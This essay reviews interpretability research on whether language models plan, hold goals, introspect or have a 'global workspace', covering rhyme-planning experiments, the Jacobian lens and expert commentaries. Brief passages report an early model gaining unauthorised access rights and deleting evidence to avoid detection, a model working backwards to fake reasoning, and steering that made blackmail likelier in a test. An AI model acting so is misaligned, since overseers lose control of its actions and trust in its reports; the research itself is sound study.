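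Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Other researchers had found that natural language autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If this holds for larger models, it seriously limits any functional scan, because "this model tends to deceive" describes what the model would do in circumstances the examiner hasn't tried.

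Comparing scans taken at different times, as doctors do, is more promising. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of the original models from those of models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The text generated from the difference revealed the word in most cases. Developers nearly always have the earlier version of a model, whereas few patients have a scan from before they fell ill.

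Anthropic already uses these tools when it examines models before release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had gained unauthorised access rights and then removed the evidence, and the texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. But in his December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey still judged such tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's longer forecast runs to between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to call it wrong.

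## What "planning" and "thinking" say about agency

In March 2025, Anthropic used what it called an "AI microscope" to study Claude and reported thoughts and plans as discoveries, whereas a radiologist takes for granted that a patient has them. Anthropic wrote in its explainer that Claude "plans ahead" when it rhymes, and that on a hard maths problem the researchers could "catch it in the act" of making up its reasoning. Such language usually describes an agent, someone who has aims and acts on them, but it also has weaker meanings, which the evidence supports much better.

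### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. It could instead have chosen the rhyme first and written a line that led there.

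The attribution graph suggested that features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Those features then helped to produce "rabbit" at the end of that line.

The researchers tested this by intervening on the original model at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token they tried.

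The words in the middle of the line changed too, so the stored word influenced more than the ending. In the original line, the "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like" by activating features that usually precede a comparison. Hunger can be called a habit without a comparison, and the line ending in "habit" has no "like".

The team also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the published successful examples ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word. The injections show that the model can use a planned word that researchers supply. It is less clear how often the model supplies one itself, since the team found planned words in only about half of its poems.

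### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* says a model plans only if an internal representation causes a later word and also causes earlier words that prepare for it. The carrot couplet meets both conditions. If a model completing "The capital of Texas" already represented "Austin" at the word "Texas", that would not be planning. Removing the representation might stop the model from writing "Austin" later, but the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. A weaker definition, which requires only that someone can predict a later word from the model's activations, is too easy to meet. The paper gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future output anyone could predict.

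A person can predict an event in a story without having planned it, as a reader does when guessing halfway through a detective story that a confession is coming. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories and used the models' activations to predict what kind of event was coming, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. The predictions beat a baseline that used only how common each kind of event was, for at least four events ahead. But beyond the next event, they had no clear advantage over predictions made from the text alone.

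People often use "plan" to mean something stronger, such as a goal that someone keeps through many steps. An *intention* is stronger still. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes it as a commitment that resists reconsideration and guides the choice of means. For example, someone who intends to visit a friend will look for a bus if the train isn't running.

The couplet supports none of these stronger senses. The plan covers one line and concerns which word to write. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, so the choice was not yet settled. The model also wrote towards "green", which a poet intent on rhyming would have rejected, although an artificially strong signal might override a person's intention too.

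### The same question in open models

Researchers have looked for similar plans in open models, and their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where they looked and what they counted as a plan.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B. The model's next line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This rhymes as well as Claude's line, but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model had improvised. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which required a comma after the list's name and then an instruction containing the number 1. When the researchers suppressed features for the coming "1", the model closed the bracket where the comma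 should have been and omitted the instruction.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 open models and reached a much more general conclusion, that planning of this kind is universal. They measured the average difference between activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at the end of a new line. In most models, the next line took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To check the words leading up to the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, they tested whether a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" would restore "trick". The models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, including for lines written under the intervention.

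The intervention worked in every model at the last word of the first line. But that word sets the rhyme, so changing its representation is much like changing the word in the prompt. At the line break, where Anthropic had found the effect, it was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two positions in 14 open models. They took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. They counted how often the second line rhymed with the first line from the run they had copied. The table shows the results for four of the models when they copied the activations at every layer at once.

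| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break clearly mattered. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but changing those activations made almost no difference, so the models weren't using that information. The test had only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between models is too large for the small sample to explain.

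The other models seem to retrieve the rhyme only as the line is ending. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced how the larger Qwen3 models do this. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry direct the model's attention back to the end of the first, where it finds the sound to match. Changing the rhyme features there changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the lines they wrote led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. These models do plan over shorter distances. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model writes "an" partly because "accountant" will follow.

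Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the line break in even smaller models. When he injected a rhyme word there, one model used it as the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and didn't change the rhyme at the end. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out". Because he might have chosen the wrong features, he also replaced the entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes Anthropic's result, because he believes Claude 3.5 Haiku is at least a hundred times larger than his models.

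Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes on some poems, and at least one open model has a similar mechanism. Other models write couplets that look just as well planned without storing a rhyme at the line break. It is therefore too general to say that language models plan their rhymes, and there is good reason to look inside a model before saying that it plans.

### From a word to a goal

A study of programming comes closer to the everyday idea of a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) drew three tests from Bratman and others: a goal should form before the action, allow different means of achieving it, and last until the agent has finished. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of steps to program, such as checking a group of words for a palindrome, and found 122 attention heads whose outputs represented the next step.

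The representation passed the first two tests. The researchers could usually read the next step from the representation three tokens before the model began to write that step. When they moved the representation from a Python program to a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same step in C++, with different code.

In the third test, the goal lasted well beyond 30 tokens, which was puzzling because this kind of model can pass information to a later token only through attention, and each transfer uses up at least one layer. The goal became readable at around layer 40 of 64, so the model could pass it on for at most 24 tokens. The researchers propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, comparing it with the code so far and working out what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads could read in the task description,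 the model switched to a different step about 94% of the time, which supports this explanation.

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that this counts as a goal on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require one continuously maintained state. The less strict accounts seem reasonable here, since a shopper who rereads a list at every shelf still has the goal of buying what is on it. But an intention should also survive obstacles, and the researchers note that models of this size don't reliably persist in this way. The goal also came from the user's prompt, so an experiment like this can't show whether a model has aims of its own that it would pursue from one task to the next.

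### Thinking, adding and being caught

In the maths problem, Claude had to work out the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily do, and the user had suggested an answer. Claude worked backwards from that answer to write steps that led to it. The suggested answer shaped the steps much as "rabbit" had shaped the earlier words in the poem. Anthropic called this planning in the poem and "motivated reasoning" in the maths problem. Working backwards in this way is alarming if someone relies on the steps, but Anthropic's phrase "catch it in the act" also implies that Claude knew it was doing wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

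Anthropic also wrote that Claude may have "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found shared features for smallness and for opposites. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages, though they had to make the new features six times as strong as in the English prompt. This is good evidence of shared concepts, but the sharing was partial. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, and only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. English also acted as a default.

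The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "language of thought" for a stronger theory, that people think in inner sentences with a grammar. Shared concepts are more like a vocabulary. The researchers could change the operation, the word and the language separately, which is a first step toward showing a grammar, but a grammar would also have to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

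Claude said it had carried the one when it added 36 and 59, but it had used a different method. Anthropic commented that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategy, but Anthropic's explanation of the mismatch doesn't require any awareness. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and it had to learn to do them another way. This matters for agency because we usually treat people's stated reasons for what they did as evidence about why they did it. People are sometimes wrong about this too, but Claude's account and its calculation came from two separately learned skills.

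Joshua Batson of Anthropic gave a related example to MIT Technology Review in January 2026. Claude agrees that bananas are yellow and denies that they are red. The team found that one part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the judgement that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true, so Claude doesn't check both claims against the same knowledge of bananas. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book with praise for one food on one page and a different food on another. It would make no sense to ask which food the book really prefers. The comparison is a useful warning against treating every contradiction as a lie, but it has a limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, and a book can't combine what is on two of its pages.

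### Who is supposed to be thinking

In "Claude thinks", the name can refer to three things. It can mean the model, a set of weights that can continue almost any text and that contains the features shared between languages. It can mean the helpful assistant, a character that training has made the model play by default, and that habitually declines to answer questions about unknown people. It can also mean a single output, produced in one run on one prompt. The plan to write "rabbit" belongs to one such run, but "Claude plans ahead" describes it as a general trait.

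In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, and two co-authors use the game of twenty questions to show why this matters. A person chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A model may say it has chosen one, but if someone reruns the final step, it can name a different object each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. The character the model is playing can say it has an object in mind even if nothing in the model corresponds to that. The carrot couplet is different, because the researchers found the candidate words in the model before it wrote the line.

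The same question arises for the emotion study of April 2026, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues identified patterns in Claude's activations for emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, so the pattern affects behaviour and doesn't just reflect the topic of the text. But a novelist's idea of desperation also affects what a desperate character does, without the novelist being desperate. The experiment is evidence about how the model produces the character's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anything feels desperate.

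### Noticing an injected "thought"

If a model could report its own internal states, there would be a better case for treating its statements about what it thinks as more than part of a role. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in October 2025, tested this by putting a known state into Claude and asking about it. To get a pattern for capital letters, for instance, Lindsey subtracted the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capitals. He told Claude that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. In control trials he injected nothing.

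At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false-alarm rate at roughly zero. In Lindsey's example, the model immediately reported the injection and connected it with loudness or shouting. It couldn't have inferred this from its own words, because it hadn't yet written anything that the injected pattern could have affected.

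In a more direct test of intention, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense. When he asked about it afterwards, Claude said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" pattern into Claude's activations from before the word, Claude said it had meant to write it. The model apparently uses its earlier activations to judge whether an output was intended. This check can be fooled, since Claude claimed an intention that Lindsey had created.

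Lindsey requires a model's report of its own state to be accurate, to depend on that state, and not to rely on the model's own output. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, which he doesn't demonstrate directly. He warns that failures remain the norm and that Claude may have invented the details it added, such as its claim that the intrusion felt "overly intense".

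Critics have a simpler explanation, that the model detects something unusual without knowing what or where it is. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the basic effect in an open model, Qwen-32B, but also cites experiments in which models that could detect injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the input text. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found that open models could notice an anomaly but often made up which concept it was. Rivera and Africa raised detection to as much as 95.5% with a little extra training. Models may already have an ability they rarely use, or training may create a new detection ability. Neither possibility would settle whether a model has conscious access to its states.

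### Shanahan's caution and a functionalist reply

Shanahan makes the general argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Suppose someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, and it answers "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, the model has really answered a question about which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written. He doesn't object to saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody is misled, but he sees a danger when a system is so fluent that people forget they are using a shorthand. He also argues that finding sophisticated mechanisms inside a model wouldn't be enough to justify such words, because a bare predictor of text can't check its output against the world and so can't mean to inform anybody. He thought the words were easier to justify for systems connected to the world, so this part of his argument is weaker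 when applied to models that can search the web or run programs.

Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a plan because of what causes it and what it causes. On this view, a mental word is accurate if using it leads to correct predictions about what will happen when someone intervenes. The word "adds" easily meets this standard. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also helped Claude work out the year of a journal article from its volume number. When they replaced it with a feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

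Claude 3.5 Haiku passes the test for "planning", in the sense of writing towards a stored word, while Gemma-2-2B fails it on the same couplet. This is the best answer to the suspicion that such terms are only wishful, since a wishful term would have fitted both models. The test is also stricter than judging by behaviour alone. People say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, but the word doesn't help them predict anything they couldn't predict from a description of the switch.

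Shanahan's worry still applies to everything else people infer from the word "plans". Someone who hears that a person is planning something expects that the person wants it, could say why, and would try another way if the first failed. The rhyme experiments tested none of these predictions. A functionalist should therefore accept "plans" for the couplet only if it is limited to what the experiments tested. Anthropic could have made that limit clear by writing that Claude 3.5 Haiku often has candidate rhymes ready before it starts a line and writes towards one of them, instead of that "Claude plans ahead".

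## The "global workspace" claim of July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic went beyond everyday words such as "planning" and used global workspace theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, to describe Claude. Critics can check the theory's predictions one by one, whereas words such as "mind" and "brain" are too vague to refute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's explainer, tests many of these predictions.

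### The theory

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain's specialist systems, or *modules*, share information through a small common channel, the workspace. One module, in an example from Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), turns the sounds of a familiar language into recognisable speech. The modules compete for access to the workspace, and only the winner's information reaches all of them. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates this with a well-known video in which a person in a gorilla suit walks among people playing a ball game. Many viewers who are counting passes never notice the gorilla. According to the theory, information about the gorilla loses the competition for the workspace.

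The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of global workspace theory for the brain, in which neurons with long fibres broadcast information. It predicts that about a quarter of a second after a person sees something, brain activity either surges and spreads widely, which is called *ignition*, or dies away. A barely visible picture triggers the surge on some trials and not on others, and intermediate responses are rare.

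The theory is mainly about *access consciousness*, one of two kinds of consciousness that the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. It means that information is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling one's actions. The other kind, *phenomenal consciousness*, means that being in a certain state feels like something. Block thought that people might have experiences they cannot report, while others, including Naccache, think that access is all there is to consciousness. A machine could have access consciousness by processing information in the right way, but philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough for experience. About five months before Anthropic's paper, Schwitzgebel answered the question in his title with "no".

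### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put a conscious thought into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns in Claude's activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, has three steps.

They first take the activation at one layer for one token and work out how a very small change to it would alter the activations at the final layer, for that token and every later one. The effect of a very small change is proportional to its size, so a table of numbers can describe it. Mathematicians call this table a Jacobian. The researchers then average the tables over many tokens in 1,000 texts:

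J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and over tokens t and t′, with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the final layer for the same token or a later one. Finally, they multiply a new activation by the averaged table and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

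lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's table for computing the scores, "norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect that depends on one text. Suppose that in three texts, a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 times the size of the push, an average of 0.5. A push in another direction changes the score by 1.5, −0.7 and −0.8 times its size, which average to zero. The lens links the first direction with "spider" but not the second, even though the second has a large effect in one text.

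An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and reads every layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, compares it with the J-lens on the small open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 of 34. The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, then "legs" and "claws".

The lens provides one direction for each token at each layer. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the directions together could describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a strength of zero or more. This is much like how a sparse autoencoder describes an activation, except that every direction comes with a word attached. The same neurons also carry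 everything else, so the J-space isn't a separate place in the model, despite its name.

### From spider to ant, and from France to China

Most of the experiments swap one word's direction for another's. If an activation contains "spider" with a strength of 3.0 and "ant" with a strength of 0.5, the swap changes "spider" to 0.5 and "ant" to 3.0 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered "6", although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. They then tried 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

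Swapping the "spider" direction took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than directly swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the "spider" swap changed the answer only because that direction contained some "8", without any reasoning about spiders, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The team also tested whether J-space directions matter more than others. They built a representation of each middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied it, and split this into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, so most of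 its effect had passed through the J-space.

According to the theory, many processes should be able to use the same item in the workspace. Anthropic illustrated this in the explainer by replacing "France" with "China" in four questions. Claude then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan.

Results were more mixed in the full experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind and 12 swaps per question. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength, which would take "spider" in the earlier example down to −2.0 and "ant" up to 5.5, raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the activation. The model may handle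 small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have found the wrong directions for them. Either way, the experiment shows that some directions serve several purposes, but not that this is true of concepts in general. Anthropic left the success rate out of its explainer.

### What Claude can do without the J-space

The theory also predicts that routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked, Claude identified the language as French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

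The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap did not affect. A word's presence in the readout is therefore not enough to show that the model is using it for the task.

In another experiment, Claude saw text wrapped at a fixed width. When it continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". A swap that turned the forties into the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

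The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge the sentiment of a text and find facts in a passage. When the directions were removed across the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and it became much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell less if it wrote out its steps, presumably because it then had less to hold in its activations. In the explainer, Anthropic described this experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely", which is an exaggeration, since about 25 directions are typically active at once and the team removed only the ten strongest.

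### Twenty-five directions, six words

Several directions can belong to one idea, so the figure of 25 doesn't mean that Claude has 25 separate thoughts. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When Claude read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any time, and only one or two in any layer. When the list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

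Together, the active directions account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. This share measures their size, not how much Claude knows or how many of its neurons are involved. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction selected in this way can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so the small share is not simply a consequence of averaging. It is therefore informative that such small components affect reasoning so much.

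The researchers also looked for ignition. They gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of two countries in various proportions. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped to one country or the other. This resembles the surge in the brain, although Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether it involves the same kind of competition.

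### Three invited commentaries

Anthropic asked three sets of experts to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

Dehaene and Naccache call the result a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a version of their theory that researchers can test in detail. They think a conscious machine would need to make information widely available and to monitor itself. They find clear evidence of the first ability in Claude and early signs of the second, such as the word "damn" appearing in the readout when Claude fails to suppress a thought. They also expect the puzzle of phenomenal consciousness to disappear once scientists understand access well enough, so the result matters more to them than it would to Block.

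They list many differences between Claude and the brain. The brain has specialised neurons for broadcasting, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Loops in the brain keep activity going even at rest, while Claude only reacts to input. Claude has no body that could feel pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of events, since a conversation doesn't change its connections. They also doubt that it has any sense of being a continuing self.

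The two neuroscientists have a stake in the theory the result supports. They also discussed drafts of the paper with Jack Lindsey and suggested experiments, and Dehaene discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped him with the first draft of the commentary. Their list of differences is more useful because they are sympathetic readers.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that Claude has some representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form one system, with shared rules for what enters it and what happens next. Representations useful for arithmetic and for stories might each have their own mechanisms and have little in common except that the lens can find both. The lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so finding that those directions have wide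 effects is weak evidence of a common broadcasting system.

Such a system would also have to meet four conditions to count as the theory's workspace, and the experiments give stronger evidence that it meets some of them than others.

| Condition | Evidence in Claude | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist modules | None | Separate processes with jobs of their own |
| Limited capacity | About six unrelated words at once | A count that includes concepts with no one-word name |
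| Broadcast to every module | Later layers amplify J-space directions up to tenfold, and some attention heads copy them between tokens | Modules to receive the broadcast |
| Current contents influence what enters next | The steps of a sum appear in order | The mechanism that lets information in |

Butlin and colleagues don't object to the name "global workspace", and they consider the finding the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on the models' internals. But they remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, which might require living cells or a body to regulate.

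Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of "cognitive space" and that the lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for investigating odd behaviour. He has no strong view on whether this resembles a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting claim.

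Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, and he reports that the core claims held up. The tests across languages worked well, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the setup. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the directions for France and Paris are closely related, swapping the country can change the capital without the model reasoning from one to the other. The replication therefore supports the lens better than it supports the reasoning result, and the evidence for that result still comes mostly from Claude.

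### Is the result built into the measure?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whom Anthropic did not invite, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the researchers' method guaranteed their result, because they defined the J-space by what the model is disposed to say and then presented its connection with reports as a sign of conscious access. More broadly, he objects that a theory equating consciousness with information available for report can never be shown to be wrong, because no report could contradict it. He adds that the simpler logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model would say, captures much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

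Gurnee and colleagues concede that some connection with reports follows from the way they built the lens. The results on reasoning don't follow so easily. A model could have kept its middle steps in a format unrelated to its vocabulary, and Nanda finds it surprising that they can be read with the lens at all. The remainder of each representation, which held most of the variance, could have had more effect than the J-space part. Swapping "Spanish" could have changed the continuation as well as the answers. These results are evidence about how Claude computes. But Hoel's objection still applies to any argument from the J-space to consciousness, because the experiments don't test whether availability for report is the right definition.

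Hoel also questions how the model's layers are divided. In Sonnet 4.5, the team compared how the lens's directions relate to each other at different layers and found three blocks, which they called sensory, workspace and motor. The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In the motor block, which comes last, the readout mostly shows the next word. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they chose the boundary between the workspace and motor blocks partly after seeing the data and have no principled definition of it. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the lens picks up both words the model is about to say and a smaller number of longer-lasting concepts. This helps explain why the boundary is hard to draw.

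Hoel cites an early analysis of open models that found no sharp division into three blocks. In Nanda's replication, Qwen had four or five overlapping bands. Gurnee and colleagues had noted that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers made them look sharper. If capable models lack the three blocks, their abilities can't depend on that division.

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Izak Tait objects to the word "workspace" because information in a transformer moves only forward during one pass, so no central place sends information back to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can do whatever a loop can do in the same number of steps. This is a reasonable answer for short computations, but for longer ones Claude has to write tokens and read them again, while a person can keep a thought going silently.

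### Tests since July

Other researchers soon studied the question in more models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* studies selective access and a global workspace in models that handle images and text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 23 models from five families and finds that the lens's directions are arranged more similarly in larger models. Most of the increase in similarity occurs below about a billion parameters, and the measurements are from late layers, where all the models are computing their text predictions. The similarity is evidence for a common format, but not for a common workspace.

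Ouro 2.6B runs the same layers several times, which gives it some of the recurrence that Claude lacks. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the model holds about five words at a time. After further training on reasoning, most of the workspace-like properties remained and ignition became sharper, but the measure of whether the model uses a language's name selectively, depending on the task, fell to zero. The contrast between routine and flexible tasks, clear in Claude's Spanish experiment, may therefore depend on how a model was trained.

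In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) test the part of the theory that Butlin and colleagues found missing, namely modules that use what the workspace sends them. They build a tiny language model in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. In one example story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. When asked where the football is, the model outputs "room". They then replace the message between the modules with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

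The answer shows how the second module uses the message. It will still be "room" if the module doesn't use the message, "kitchen" if the module passes on a finished answer from the message, and "hospital" if the message only names Bill and the module looks him up in its own memory. The model gave the answer expected from a lookup in 97% of cases. He and Wu also trained two models on different data and found that one passed on finished answers while the other combined information. But removing the channel or making an ordinary swap had the same effect on both models.

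This caution applies to the experiments on Claude, which are mostly removals and swaps. The change in the answer from "8" to "6" shows that the "ant" direction affects the answer, but it doesn't show that a module received "ant" and looked up how many legs ants have. The timing check makes it less likely that the direction already contained the answer. But researchers would have to find parts of Claude with separate knowledge before they could run the football test on it.

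*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, is less demanding. It accepts the J-space as a direct example of a global workspace, but only within a single pass through the model, so it does not count the J-space as evidence of the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic opened the explainer by describing how the reader's brain controls posture and breathing unnoticed, while other brain activity is "consciously accessible". It then reported a similar distinction in Claude. The paper opens similarly, by comparing a mind to an ocean. Gurnee and colleagues also write there that they "take no position" on how access relates to experience.

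In the explainer's section on consciousness, Anthropic repeated that its experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences, but it made a stronger claim about access. It wrote that finding the J-space lets researchers meaningfully distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from its automatic ones. The paper gives much less support for this. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space, and they suggest that one could simply define "automatic" as not needing it. Under that definition, a "deliberate" decision is only one that depended on the J-space, whereas in ordinary speech the word suggests that someone considered the options and is responsible for the choice.

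Anthropic also suggested that Claude's workspace is made of words because Claude can act only by producing words. But the lens has one direction for each token, so it could not have found anything else. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their account may be incomplete. The lens can't find a phrase as a unit, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this limit. The lens also can't show how concepts are related, such as which of "spider", "legs" and "eight" belongs to which, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts. The explainer mentions the limit to single tokens but not the readouts the researchers couldn't interpret.

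When the researchers removed J-space directions while Claude described its own experience, its language became flat and mechanical. Anthropic pointed out in the explainer that the same thing happened when Claude described another person's experience in an imagined scene. The J-space therefore contributes to writing about experience, whether Claude's or someone else's, and the change in language, though easy to misread, is not evidence that Claude had lost an experience of its own.

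### The finding without the name

The main finding can be stated without the word "workspace". Claude's middle layers represent some intermediate results in directions linked to words. Later layers can use the same direction to answer different questions, and much routine text production doesn't depend on these directions.

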